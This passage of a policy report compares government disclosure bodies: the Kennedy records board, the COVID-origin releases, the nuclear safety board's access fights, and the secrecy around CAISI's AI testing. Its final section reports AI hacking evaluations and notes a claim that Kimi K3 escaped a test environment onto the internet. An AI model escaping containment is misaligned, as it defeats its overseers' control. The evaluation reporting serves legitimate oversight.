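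Congress could require ODNI to list the disclosed flaws once the software's makers had issued patches. Most publicly known flaws have a number in a public catalog, so ODNI could identify them that way. Security researchers could then confirm the patches, which would supply the figure that ODNI says it can't provide. But foreign governments could also search their old records for signs that someone had used those flaws against them, and so discover American spying. That risk is serious for the ten flaws that agencies had kept in earlier years, but smaller for the 29 that they disclosed after a first review, since agencies would have had less time to use them.

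A less risky remedy would be to publish how many flaws the board reviewed and how many it kept. Foreign spies would learn roughly how many flaws the board had withheld that year, but not which products they affected. The NSA secretariat already has to record each decision, so an inspector general could compare the published totals with the secretariat's files and report publicly whether they matched. Classified tests of AI models' hacking ability would need a similar internal check, because outsiders don't see those tests either.

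## One-time orders to open records: the Kennedy assassination files and the origin of COVID-19

Executive branch officials decide how much the public may read of a surveillance ruling, a report on air strikes or a count of software flaws. For records of President John F. Kennedy's assassination, Congress gave that decision in 1992 to a board of five private citizens, who could order agencies to declassify documents and whom only the president could overrule. In 2023 Congress ordered the director of national intelligence to declassify intelligence on the origin of COVID-19, but it created no board and let the director decide how much to publish.

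### How the Kennedy law shifted the burden of proof

Kennedy died in Dallas on November 22, 1963. The Warren Commission concluded the next year that Lee Harvey Oswald had killed him, acting alone, but many Americans never believed it. Nearly a million pages compiled by official investigations were still secret in 1992, according to the House Subcommittee on National Security, International Affairs, and Criminal Justice. Oliver Stone's 1991 film *JFK* had made the secrecy a widespread complaint.

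U.S. Congress' *The President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act of 1992* (1992) starts from a presumption of immediate disclosure. Agencies had to find their records on the assassination, send them to the National Archives and justify anything they wanted to hold back. The usual reasonable expectation of damage was not enough. An agency needed "clear and convincing evidence" that release would do one of five things:

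- reveal an intelligence agent who still needed protection, a method still in use, or another current matter whose disclosure would demonstrably harm national security
- put a living informant at substantial risk
- seriously invade someone's privacy
- betray a promise of confidentiality that still needed protection
- expose methods that the Secret Service or a similar agency still used to protect officials

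The harm also had to outweigh the public interest in disclosure, except where an informant's safety was at stake. Most of these grounds concern present dangers, so an agency could not keep a record closed merely because it had been sensitive in 1963.

The president appointed the board's members after considering names suggested by associations of historians, archivists and lawyers. None could work for the government or have taken part in an earlier investigation, and the president could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. They held security clearances, so they could read the documents agencies wanted to withhold. They also decided which documents counted as assassination records.

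An agency that lost a board vote could appeal only to the president, who could not delegate the decision and had to explain it within 30 days in an unclassified statement. The board thought this made agencies choose their appeals carefully, because each one used up political capital. When the board let an agency withhold something, it tried to get the agency to release the rest of the document, a summary or substitute wording. From substitute wording, a reader might at least learn that a missing word was the name of a CIA officer.

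### Four years of rulings

The board's members took office in April 1994, 18 months after the law passed and halfway through the three years Congress had allowed. Congress extended the board's term twice, and the board closed on September 30, 1998. The second extension authorized $1.6 million for the final year.

In its final report, the Assassination Records Review Board (1998) said it had voted on more than 27,000 previously redacted records, and that agencies had agreed to release over 33,000 more. The whole collection had reached more than four million pages, but that figure overstates the board's effect, because agencies had sent some of the records to the Archives, or opened them to the public, before the board existed.

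At first the board members argued over individual names, dates and file numbers, although the agencies would have preferred to settle whole categories at once. This was slow, but it produced a set of precedents that the board called its "common law". Once agencies could predict when the board would overrule them, they began releasing many similar records without waiting for a vote.

The board also found records that nobody had listed. It obtained two sets of original notes from the Dallas police's interrogation of Oswald, although researchers had believed that no such notes survived. Because it defined "assassination record" broadly, it could open papers on US policy toward Cuba and Vietnam in the early 1960s. It published no verdict on who killed Kennedy, because Congress had asked it only to release the records.

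### How agencies resisted

By the board's own account, most agencies eventually cooperated, but some had to be pushed. A few CIA officers, nearly all from the branch that runs spies, refused any compromise. The agency was also reluctant to show whole files to the board's staff, and it let only one or two of them see some sets of files. Its first searches, in 1992 and 1993, had missed several files on Oswald, including a multivolume file from its security office. The agency found those files only because the board kept asking about particular records.

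In January 1995 the Secret Service destroyed reports on the protection of Kennedy during some of his trips in the fall of 1963. The 1992 law already prohibited the destruction of assassination records. The board learned of this about a week later, while drafting a request for more of the Service's records. It demanded an explanation and received one, but the law set no penalty for breaking it.

The State Department was supposed to help the Review Board obtain foreign records, particularly the Soviet security service's surveillance files on Oswald. The board called the department "more of a hindrance than a help" and complained that cables meant for the board sat on officials' desks for months.

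Agencies could also wait for the board to close. In March 1998 the FBI told the board that it would need until February 2000 to process its records, well over a year after the board was due to close. After a series of meetings, the FBI promised to finish sooner, but it was still processing some material when the board wrote its final report. The Assassination Records Review Board's *Review Board Recommendations* concludes that the fixed closing date let uncooperative agencies "simply try to outlast the Board" and advises against setting one in future laws.

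From late 1996 the board asked each agency to describe its searches in a declaration under penalty of perjury. This made it riskier for officials to lie about a search, but they could still miss records. In February 2025 the FBI announced that a new search had found about 2,400 more records connected with the assassination.

### What happened once the board had closed

The duty to disclose continued after the board closed. The law required agencies to open every remaining record in full by October 26, 2017, unless the president certified that an identifiable harm outweighed the public interest. But by then nobody independent was examining the agencies' arguments before they reached the White House. The Review Board had asked in 1998 who would "represent the interest of openness" in later disputes.

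President Trump released some of the records on the day of the deadline and gave agencies six more months for the rest. In April 2018 he allowed them to keep many redactions until October 2021. President Biden then postponed the deadline again, at first because the pandemic had slowed the agencies' review. After large releases in 2021 and 2022, he issued what he called a final certification in June 2023. By then more than 99% of the collection was public, and agencies could withhold the remaining information until particular events, such as a person's death, made it safe to release.

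The striking contrast with the board's years is not entirely fair to the two presidents, because the records still closed by 2017 included many of the hardest cases, among them information that the board itself had agreed to postpone. But the law had given agencies 25 years to prepare, and it is difficult to see why they needed several more to explain what harm would follow from releasing documents about events in 1963.

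In January 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan a full release of the Kennedy files. The National Archives began posting tens of thousands of pages on March 18, a day after Trump announced the date. The files contained the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people, many of whom had worked for congressional investigations in the 1970s and some of whom were still alive. The government offered them credit monitoring and new numbers. The 1992 law allowed agencies to withhold private details of this kind, and reviewers could have removed the Social Security numbers without hiding anything about the assassination.

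### Ninety days to declassify the origin of COVID-19

In the *COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023*, the U.S. Congress gave the DNI 90 days to declassify "any and all information" on possible links between the pandemic and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a coronavirus research center in the Chinese city where the outbreak began. Congress was unusually specific about some of this information. For each researcher at the institute who fell ill in autumn 2019, the DNI had to give the person's name, symptoms, date of illness, job, contact with coronavirus research, and whether they had visited a hospital. All this had to go into an unclassified report, with only the redactions the DNI considered necessary to protect sources and methods.

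The Senate passed the bill unanimously, and Biden signed it on March 20. In *Statement on Signing the COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023*, Biden (2023) promised to share as much as possible, consistent with the president's constitutional authority to protect national security information. He had therefore claimed the power to withhold some information before the review began.

The report was due on June 18, and ODNI (2023) published it on June 23. It contained about five pages of findings, and most of the rest was a glossary. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought the virus had probably reached humans from an infected animal. The FBI and the Energy Department thought a laboratory incident more likely, and the CIA and one other agency could not decide. The report also disclosed that the institute's staff had worked with scientists connected to the Chinese military and, as of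 January 2019, had done experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses in laboratories with only moderate safety controls.

ODNI wrote that "several" researchers had been sick, and that some of their symptoms were consistent with COVID-19 but could be explained by other illnesses. It had no indication that any of them had gone to the hospital with COVID-like symptoms. It named none of them, and the only detail it gave about an individual was that one researcher may have been hospitalized for a non-respiratory condition.

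Two Senate sponsors, Josh Hawley and Mike Braun, complained that the DNI had missed the deadline and produced "a paltry five pages". They demanded a complete report within seven business days, according to *Hawley, Braun Slam Biden Administration for Failure to Release All Information* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). Representative Mike Gallagher, the House sponsor, said in a statement carried by WisPolitics that the release contained none of the researchers' names, symptoms or research roles. He slightly overstated the omissions, since the release described the symptoms in general terms and reported that some of the researchers had studied animal viruses.

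ODNI had a reasonable argument for withholding the names. If the names came from an informant or intercepted messages, official confirmation could help China find the source, even though the *Wall Street Journal* had published three of them that week. But the law called for information on each researcher, and ODNI could have listed them individually with their names blacked out. Because ODNI described them almost entirely as a group, readers can't tell whether those with COVID-like symptoms were the ones who worked on coronaviruses.

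ODNI also moved some of the information into a classified annex, which the law does not mention. Congress had ordered the DNI to make public what the agencies knew, but it received a partly classified report written by the people who held the secrets. No outside board existed to read both the public and classified parts, so the law's sponsors could only threaten to call the DNI to testify.

### The documents released in June 2026

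The next large release came three years later, under a different administration. On June 18, 2026, shortly before leaving office, DNI Tulsi Gabbard published 67 documents under the headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Anthony Fauci led the US institute for infectious disease research during the pandemic. ODNI attributed the release to Trump's transparency policy and accused Fauci of manipulating intelligence assessments and lying to Congress.

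DiResta (2026) argues in *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove* that the documents do not support those charges. They show that Fauci received a briefing in 2021 and recommended scientists for analysts to consult. Officials considered using Fauci as an outside reviewer of their assessment but decided against it because of an apparent conflict of interest. DiResta is a sharp critic of Gabbard, but she cites documents by number, so readers can check her account. ODNI's own 2023 report had found no sign that the institute held the virus or a close ancestor before the pandemic.

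The release does add to the public record. Fox News' *Tulsi Gabbard’s claims about US funding biolabs worldwide draw response* found that some of the documents had apparently not been reported before, and even DiResta recommends reading them for the agencies' internal debate. But The Washington Times (2026) described many as heavily redacted, and the release contains a good deal of padding. ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) includes published scientific papers and a press release, lists the same meeting agenda twice, and dates one email five weeks after the release. None of the titles in the index mentions the sick researchers whose details Congress ordered published in 2023.

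The Kennedy board had to consider every redaction that an agency requested, whatever the document suggested about Oswald. Gabbard, Trump's director of national intelligence (DNI), could choose which documents to publish and announce a conclusion with them, and nobody outside the government could see what she had left out. Biden's DNI had the same discretion and published less than the law's sponsors wanted, while Gabbard published a selection that fit an accusation.

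### Why such boards have dealt with the past

An outside board might also have disappointed the COVID law's sponsors. The Kennedy records were about 30 years old when Congress passed the 1992 law, and Congress found that few could still need protection. The Wuhan intelligence was at most a few years old, and some of the sources were probably still in use. Under the 1992 standard, a board could properly have withheld much of it. The board could also have forced ODNI to justify each omission and publish a summary or substitute wording.

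The same difficulty is greater for a program that is still running. Its methods are still in use, so exceptions that were narrow for old records would cover a large part of its files. The president who hears the appeals is also responsible for the program, whereas President Clinton had little personal stake in what the CIA did in 1963. The program also keeps producing records, so a board would need to last at least as long as the program does.

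The Assassination Records Review Board recommended its model for "extraordinary circumstances" of lasting public controversy, which it expected to be few. Congress has rarely used the model since. A law signed in January 2019 created a similar board for unsolved killings of the civil rights era, which are also a closed set of events with old records.

Some of the board's methods might still transfer. Precedents are most useful when the same kind of information recurs, as it would in a program's regular reports, and a cleared outsider can read a current document as easily as an old one. The obstacle is at least partly political. The board recalled that writing its access standards into law had nearly caused a constitutional fight, even though the president kept the final decision and the assassination had happened three decades earlier.

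Congress has considered extending the model to programs that might still exist. In July 2023 Senators Chuck Schumer and Mike Rounds proposed a nine-member board for government records on unidentified aerial phenomena, an official term for UFOs. Some former officials had alleged that agencies and contractors were secretly studying recovered craft. The proposal copied the Kennedy law's presumption of disclosure and would have let the government take any such material from private companies. The Senate included the proposal in the annual defense bill, but the board was dropped in negotiations with the House.

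The version Congress enacted in December 2023 created a collection at the National Archives and required agencies to search for their records and send them there. Schumer and Rounds tried and failed to add the board in 2024 and 2025. Agencies therefore judge their own reasons for withholding these records, and if an agency is hiding a program, its own officials decide whether the public learns of it.

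## Public safety findings from inside the nuclear weapons complex

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) to review safety at the sites where the Energy Department and its contractors build, maintain and take apart US nuclear weapons. Its staff can read classified documents and watch classified work, and they publish much of what they find. The board is the closest example of public safety reporting on a secret program while the program is running. Since early 2025, though, the administration has weakened the board without changing its law, by leaving seats empty and refusing to give it information.

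### An adviser with no power to give orders

During the Cold War the department ran its weapons plants without independent oversight and put production first. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) describes serious harm to workers, nearby communities and the environment. By the late 1980s the Cold War was waning, and the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had made lawmakers doubt that the department could police itself, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

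The president appoints the board's five members, all nuclear safety experts, with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. In mid-2025 the board had about 110 staff to cover roughly 100 facilities at ten sites. It can't write regulations, impose penalties or stop work, and the department still regulates its own plants. The board's influence therefore depends on seeing the work and publishing advice that the department would find awkward to ignore.

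### From a site visit to a public answer

Resident inspectors at five sites, including Los Alamos in New Mexico and the Pantex Plant in Texas, write a weekly report on what they observe. Engineers who cover the other five sites write a monthly one. The board posts these reports on its website, and the trade press reads them. ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (October 2026) used a September staff report to describe two narrowly avoided accidents at the department's disposal site for weapons waste.

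The board writes to the department about more serious problems. In fiscal 2024 it sent 20 letters with technical reports, and ten of them required a reply. One concerned a planned plutonium plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, whose designers had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and leave before receiving any radiation. *The Public Health and Welfare*, a title of the U.S. Code, makes these "reporting requirements" binding on the energy secretary and lets the board demand classified information in the reply.

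A formal recommendation is the board's strongest instrument, because the secretary must answer it in public. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* and the section after it set out the procedure:

1. The board sends the secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It sends the final version and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The public then has 30 days to comment.
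3. Within 45 days of publication, the secretary must accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part, and publish the answer. The board can allow up to 45 days more.
4. If the secretary rejects any of it, the board must reaffirm or revise its advice. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to Congress.
5. If the secretary accepts, the department normally has 90 days to write a plan and a year to carry it out. If it needs longer, it must explain the delay to Congress.

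If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, it sends its recommendation to the president, who decides whether to accept it. The secretary can also tell the president and Congress that a recommendation is impracticable for budget reasons or would interfere with keeping the weapons stockpile at its required size.

The 45-day deadline is much firmer than the one for surveillance court opinions. It runs from a date printed in the Federal Register, so the department can't postpone it by starting late. But the mandatory procedure covers only recommendations. The law permits the board to issue other unclassified reports but doesn't require it to, so the weekly site reports are public because the board chooses to publish them.

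The duty to publish does not apply to classified information, or to some unclassified details about nuclear materials and security that the secretary can restrict. The board also may not disclose anything else that the law protects, including the department's internal deliberations. Unlike the surveillance law, this one does not require anyone to publish a summary in place of what is withheld. That is probably less of a problem here, because the board writes its own findings and can leave secrets out from the start.

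### What the secretary may refuse

The secretary can reject any of the board's recommendations but must make the reasons public. The department must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information it "considers necessary". The secretary may deny access only to a person who lacks the right security clearance or does not need the information for their duties.

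If the board makes a request in writing, the secretary must put any refusal in writing. Twice a year, the board must send Congress's defense committees a list of these refusals, and the secretary must send them a list with reasons.

### What happened to the board's advice

In 2019, the board recommended better protection for people working near the tritium facilities at the Savannah River Site. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear weapons, and the site processes it for the stockpile. The board was concerned that a major accident, such as a fire started by an earthquake, could give people working nearby a significant dose of radiation. The department rejected the recommendation.

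The board then used its power to demand reports. In October 2023 it required the department to report and brief it every year on safety system upgrades and unfinished safety analyses. The department was evidently making, or at least planning, some improvements four years after it rejected the advice, although it might have done so anyway. DNFSB (2026) told Congress in July 2026 that the department had missed the report due on April 4 and given no explanation. A resident of South Carolina could have followed the dispute from the recommendation to the missed report without learning anything about how a warhead uses tritium.

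Accepting a recommendation doesn't guarantee that the department will finish the work. In March 2020, the DNFSB published *Recommendation 2020-01*, on the department's nuclear safety rules. The department later wrote a plan to carry it out, but in July 2026 the board was still waiting for some of the promised steps.

In January 2024, the board issued its most recent recommendation, on moving radioactive materials around Los Alamos. The department requires its contractors to identify possible accidents on such trips and ways to prevent them. According to GAO, the board found that the laboratory had not analyzed some possible accidents, such as a vehicle crashing off a cliff, and that its safety controls were inadequate. The board advised the department to correct the laboratory's safety document and strengthen its own general rules for transport within sites.

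The board has also published warnings about the Los Alamos building where staff handle plutonium for weapons in glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. One caught fire in June 2026, and the board told Congress it was the fourth preventable glove box fire since 2023, according to Horwath (2026), in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*. Most of the building's glove boxes lacked the required automatic fire suppression. The public therefore knows about a specific hazard in one of the most secret buildings in the country, but four such fires in about three years suggest that publicity has not been enough to fix it.

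### Where safety and weapon design come apart

Most of the board's findings are about ordinary industrial dangers such as fires, vehicle crashes and poorly designed buildings. A reader can understand that a glove box has no fire suppression without knowing the shape of the plutonium part inside it, but a finding that an AI model can do something dangerous may itself be sensitive. The department also had decades of experience deciding which nuclear information was secret before the board existed, so they did not have to invent the categories.

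By law, the board's functions do not include "the safety of atomic weapons", but it must have access to any information on weapons that it needs for its other work. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code show that in 1991 Congress brought the assembly and testing of nuclear explosives under the board's oversight and excluded the safety of the weapons themselves. The board can therefore examine how technicians assemble a warhead and the building they do it in, but not whether the warhead's design is safe.

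This boundary is hardest to apply at Pantex, where staff assemble and take apart nuclear explosives and the weapon is the main hazard. They use electrical testers that could cause an accident by sending stray current into an explosive. The testers are plant equipment, which the board may review, but they also check whether some of a weapon's safety components work. In March 2026 the department stopped supporting the board's review of the testers while it considered whether the review was within the board's authority.

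The board has been able to publish findings even about Pantex. In October 2025 it released the results of an investigation into workers' allegations about quality checks on components that keep nuclear explosives safe while Pantex staff work on them. The board listed 19 possible improvements and required a reply by April 15, 2026, but the department did not send one. In both Pantex cases, getting the department to cooperate has been harder than writing about weapons work without revealing secrets.

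### The 2018 order and Congress's response

From 1996 the department dealt with the board under a manual they had developed together. In May 2018 the department replaced the manual with Order 140.1, which it wrote without collaborating with the board. The deputy energy secretary testified that the manual was outdated and had blurred the difference between the department, which owns and regulates the plants, and its outside advisers.

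That distinction is fair, but the order went well beyond it. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that the order restricted the board's access in ways that the law did not allow for. At a hearing in August 2018, the board's technical director warned that the order could cut the number of facilities open to the board by about 70%, Defense Daily reported. It could also block the board's access to contractors' analyses of a facility's hazards. The secretary replied that the order did not hinder the board's work.

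Congress sided with the board in December 2019. It changed "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access" and extended that access to every defense nuclear facility, regardless of its official hazard rating. It also limited the grounds for refusing access and added the reports to Congress. In return, the board may not publish the department's deliberations, so officials can share drafts without worrying that they will be published online. The department issued a new order in June 2020, and the two agencies signed an agreement on access in 2022.

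The amendment seems to have worked for several years. The figures for 2021 and 2022 below come from ExchangeMonitor's *DOE green-lighted DNFSB access to nuclear sites in first half of 2022* (2022), and the rest from the board's own reports to Congress, including those of DNFSB (2025) and DNFSB (2026):

| Period | Refusals |
|---|---|
| 2021 | None |
| January–June 2022 | None |
| January–June 2025 | None |
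| July–December 2025 | None formally, but delayed answers |
| January–June 2026 | Eight |

### The refusals of 2026

On March 10, 2026, two senior department officials sent the managers of its sites a memo on dealing with the board. The officials told staff not to share drafts of safety standards or other deliberative information. Staff were to hold any request they believed might be outside the board's authority and refer it to headquarters. The memo describes the board as an advisory body that may review only standards already in force, and only at defense nuclear facilities.

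The department is right that the board can't give orders and has no authority over non-defense facilities or the safety of weapon designs. Its argument for withholding information is much weaker. The law lets the board decide what information is necessary. The memo also cites the exclusion for weapon safety but leaves out the next sentence, which gives the board access to weapons information. Congress would have had little reason to forbid the board to publish deliberative information if the board was never supposed to receive any. DNFSB (2026) made these points to the energy secretary in a letter on April 29 and asked for an answer within 30 days, but got none.

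In July the board told Congress that its access problems were the worst in its history. The department had refused to release the technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules for two parts of Pantex. It had also withheld schedules for underground experiments in Nevada that use nuclear material without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. The department's Nevada office sent the board some safety reports but blacked out passages about other facilities, a step officials normally take with documents for the public rather than for the government's own safety reviewers.

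The public could learn about the refusals because the board reported them. *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (DNFSB, 2026), a monthly site report by the board's staff, describes a "recent trend" of refusals. The July report to Congress lists each refusal and why the board wanted the information. Newspapers also covered the refusals, including the Nevada Independent in November (Neugeboren, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, 2026). But the publicity had not persuaded the department to change its position.

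At the time of the refusals, the department was speeding up weapons production and had relaxed some of its safety standards, including limits on radiation exposure, according to a Seattle Times article quoted in SRS Watch's *DOE’s Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026).

### A board with one member

The board has lacked its three-member quorum since January 2025. Its acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left when his term ended in October 2025, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). The White House has not nominated enough people to restore the quorum. The 2019 law that strengthened the board's access also stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired, so Congress accidentally made it easier for a president to empty the board by not replacing them.

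Without a quorum, the board loses its power to issue formal recommendations. The Spokesman-Review reported in October 2025 that this would happen by January if the administration did not fill the seats. The law still requires the secretary to respond publicly to recommendations, but without a quorum there can be no new ones.

Before leaving, Summers gave senior staff the authority to issue reporting requirements, according to ExchangeMonitor. Some department officials have claimed that they need not answer certain requests while the board lacks a quorum. The board disagrees, and nothing in the law makes the secretary's duty to cooperate depend on the number of members. The board can also subpoena evidence and ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but only the chair or a member the chair has designated can sign one. Lee has signed the board's 2026 letters as "Board Member", so it is unclear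 whether anyone can now sign a subpoena.

The board's staff still publish site reports, but they may soon have fewer incident records to check. In August 2026 the department revised 46 of its internal directives and cancelled four others under an initiative called Project Velocity. In a November letter posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked the department's inspector general to investigate, partly because they feared the changes would end standardized reporting of incidents and injuries. The department describes the changes as a move from following procedures to accountability for results. If the lawmakers are right, the staff's public reports will depend more on what an inspector happens to see.

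## AI model testing: from public reports to a classified process

The nuclear safety board publishes its findings under a law that Congress has strengthened, but no such law covers the government's main AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It published some of its results until June 2026, when the White House moved tests of AI models' hacking ability into a classified process and officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

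### What CAISI published before June 2026

One of the last evaluations before the change was of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese "open-weight" model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI (2026) tested it in April and published the results on May 1. It used nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, in five areas. For hacking, it assembled 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. For software engineering, it used a public benchmark and one of its own, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

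The results for DeepSeek and two American models were:

| Benchmark | Area | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
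| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI combined these scores using a method from school testing that treats the models as students. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the scores, giving each of the five areas equal weight. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 got 1260 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and DeepSeek got 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek means that its odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high.

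CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own report, using benchmarks the company chose, suggested a gap of about two months.

Readers have ample grounds to question the eight-month figure. DeepSeek nearly matched the American models in science and mathematics, so the gap comes mostly from three benchmarks. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks, but it disclosed this. It explained that it had chosen its benchmarks before seeing any results and had reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup. It kept the PortBench tasks private so that developers could not train models on them, but it published the scores.

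CAISI's public reports covered only a small part of its work. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to MeriTalk, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. That figure counts all completed evaluations, whether or not CAISI published them. The evaluations it published in detail include three of Chinese models: the V4 Pro evaluation, an earlier one of DeepSeek's security flaws and censorship, and one of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The V4 Pro report included American models for comparison. The public was therefore already missing most of what CAISI knew, particularly about American models before their release.

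### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on June 2. It gives officials 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, share responsibility for the process. The order does not name CAISI, and the director of CAISI's parent agency has only a consulting role, on behalf of the Commerce Department.

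Officials also have to set the level of hacking ability above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

The same section calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered
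- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. News reports usually describe them as coming before the wider release. The order promises developers confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. It also bars using the section to create a mandatory license for new models.

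Only one phrase in the section deals with disclosing results. Officials are to develop the process while "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order does not define "appropriate" or make entirely clear who decides what is. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) took the order to mean that the NSA director does. The order's next sentence does assign the director "such a determination", but that phrase more naturally refers to setting the threshold for covered models.

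The order doesn't require anyone to tell the public how models performed, how many the government tested or how many passed the threshold. It doesn't require a report to Congress either. The law requires a public summary when a surveillance opinion is withheld, but an official could withhold every AI assessment without publishing any summary. The order also creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

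The classified process, however, covers only hacking. The order leaves out tests of whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon or will deceive its users, and it doesn't require CAISI to stop publishing. It could still limit CAISI's reports indirectly, because a CAISI evaluation that quoted the NSA's classified scores would have to be classified too.

### The reported instruction to stop publishing

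A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Journal* relied on unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The officials were worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government.

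The White House did not deny the story. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The administration has not published the instruction, so outsiders can't tell whether it covered all evaluations or when it was supposed to end.

Members of both parties objected. On June 26 Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd supported the NSA's involvement and acknowledged the danger of foreign governments stealing American technology. But he argued that open findings help researchers and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

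Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary in August to ask why officials had blocked CAISI's reports. He asked for an answer by September 1 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own 2025 AI plan had told it to publish such evaluations "as appropriate".

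The June instruction doesn't fully explain that omission. CAISI covered censorship in its September 2025 report on DeepSeek, but its May 2026 report on V4 Pro, published a month before the reported halt, has no results on the subject. CAISI may have dropped the tests or stopped publishing them. In either case, a plan that called for publication "as appropriate" gave Khanna little basis for insisting that the department publish results.

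CAISI was also poorly placed to resist. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, in April after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Between the two departures, the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

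### What the government has published since

The halt was partial. On July 23, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's newest model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) deals entirely with hacking, which is also the subject of the classified process.

The testers first used a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets a description of each flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. In the most serious outcome, the attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

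The second test was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. According to the assessment, the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access, but the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

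So officials could publish hacking scores after June without showing attackers how to carry out the attacks. They included scores for American models tested with their safeguards switched off. But the text gives those scores as averages or without the models' names, whereas the DeepSeek evaluation in May had named GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6.

The administration may have made an exception for Chinese models because the assessment's main finding was that Kimi K3 was well behind the American ones. That finding would be convenient for the government, though the assessment also contains the unwelcome finding that more than a few models can now complete the simulated attack. Outsiders also have the least need for government reports on Chinese open-weight models, because they can test these models themselves. According to Khanna's letter, an independent researcher reported in August that Kimi K3 had escaped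 from a test environment onto the internet. Only the developer, the government and the chosen partners can run a similar check on an unreleased American model.

Work on testing methods has stayed public too. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, which it developed with CAISI. It contains 600 chemistry questions that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 leading models and found that they often answered questions even when they recognized the possible harm. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on a draft about measuring how much a model helps its user.

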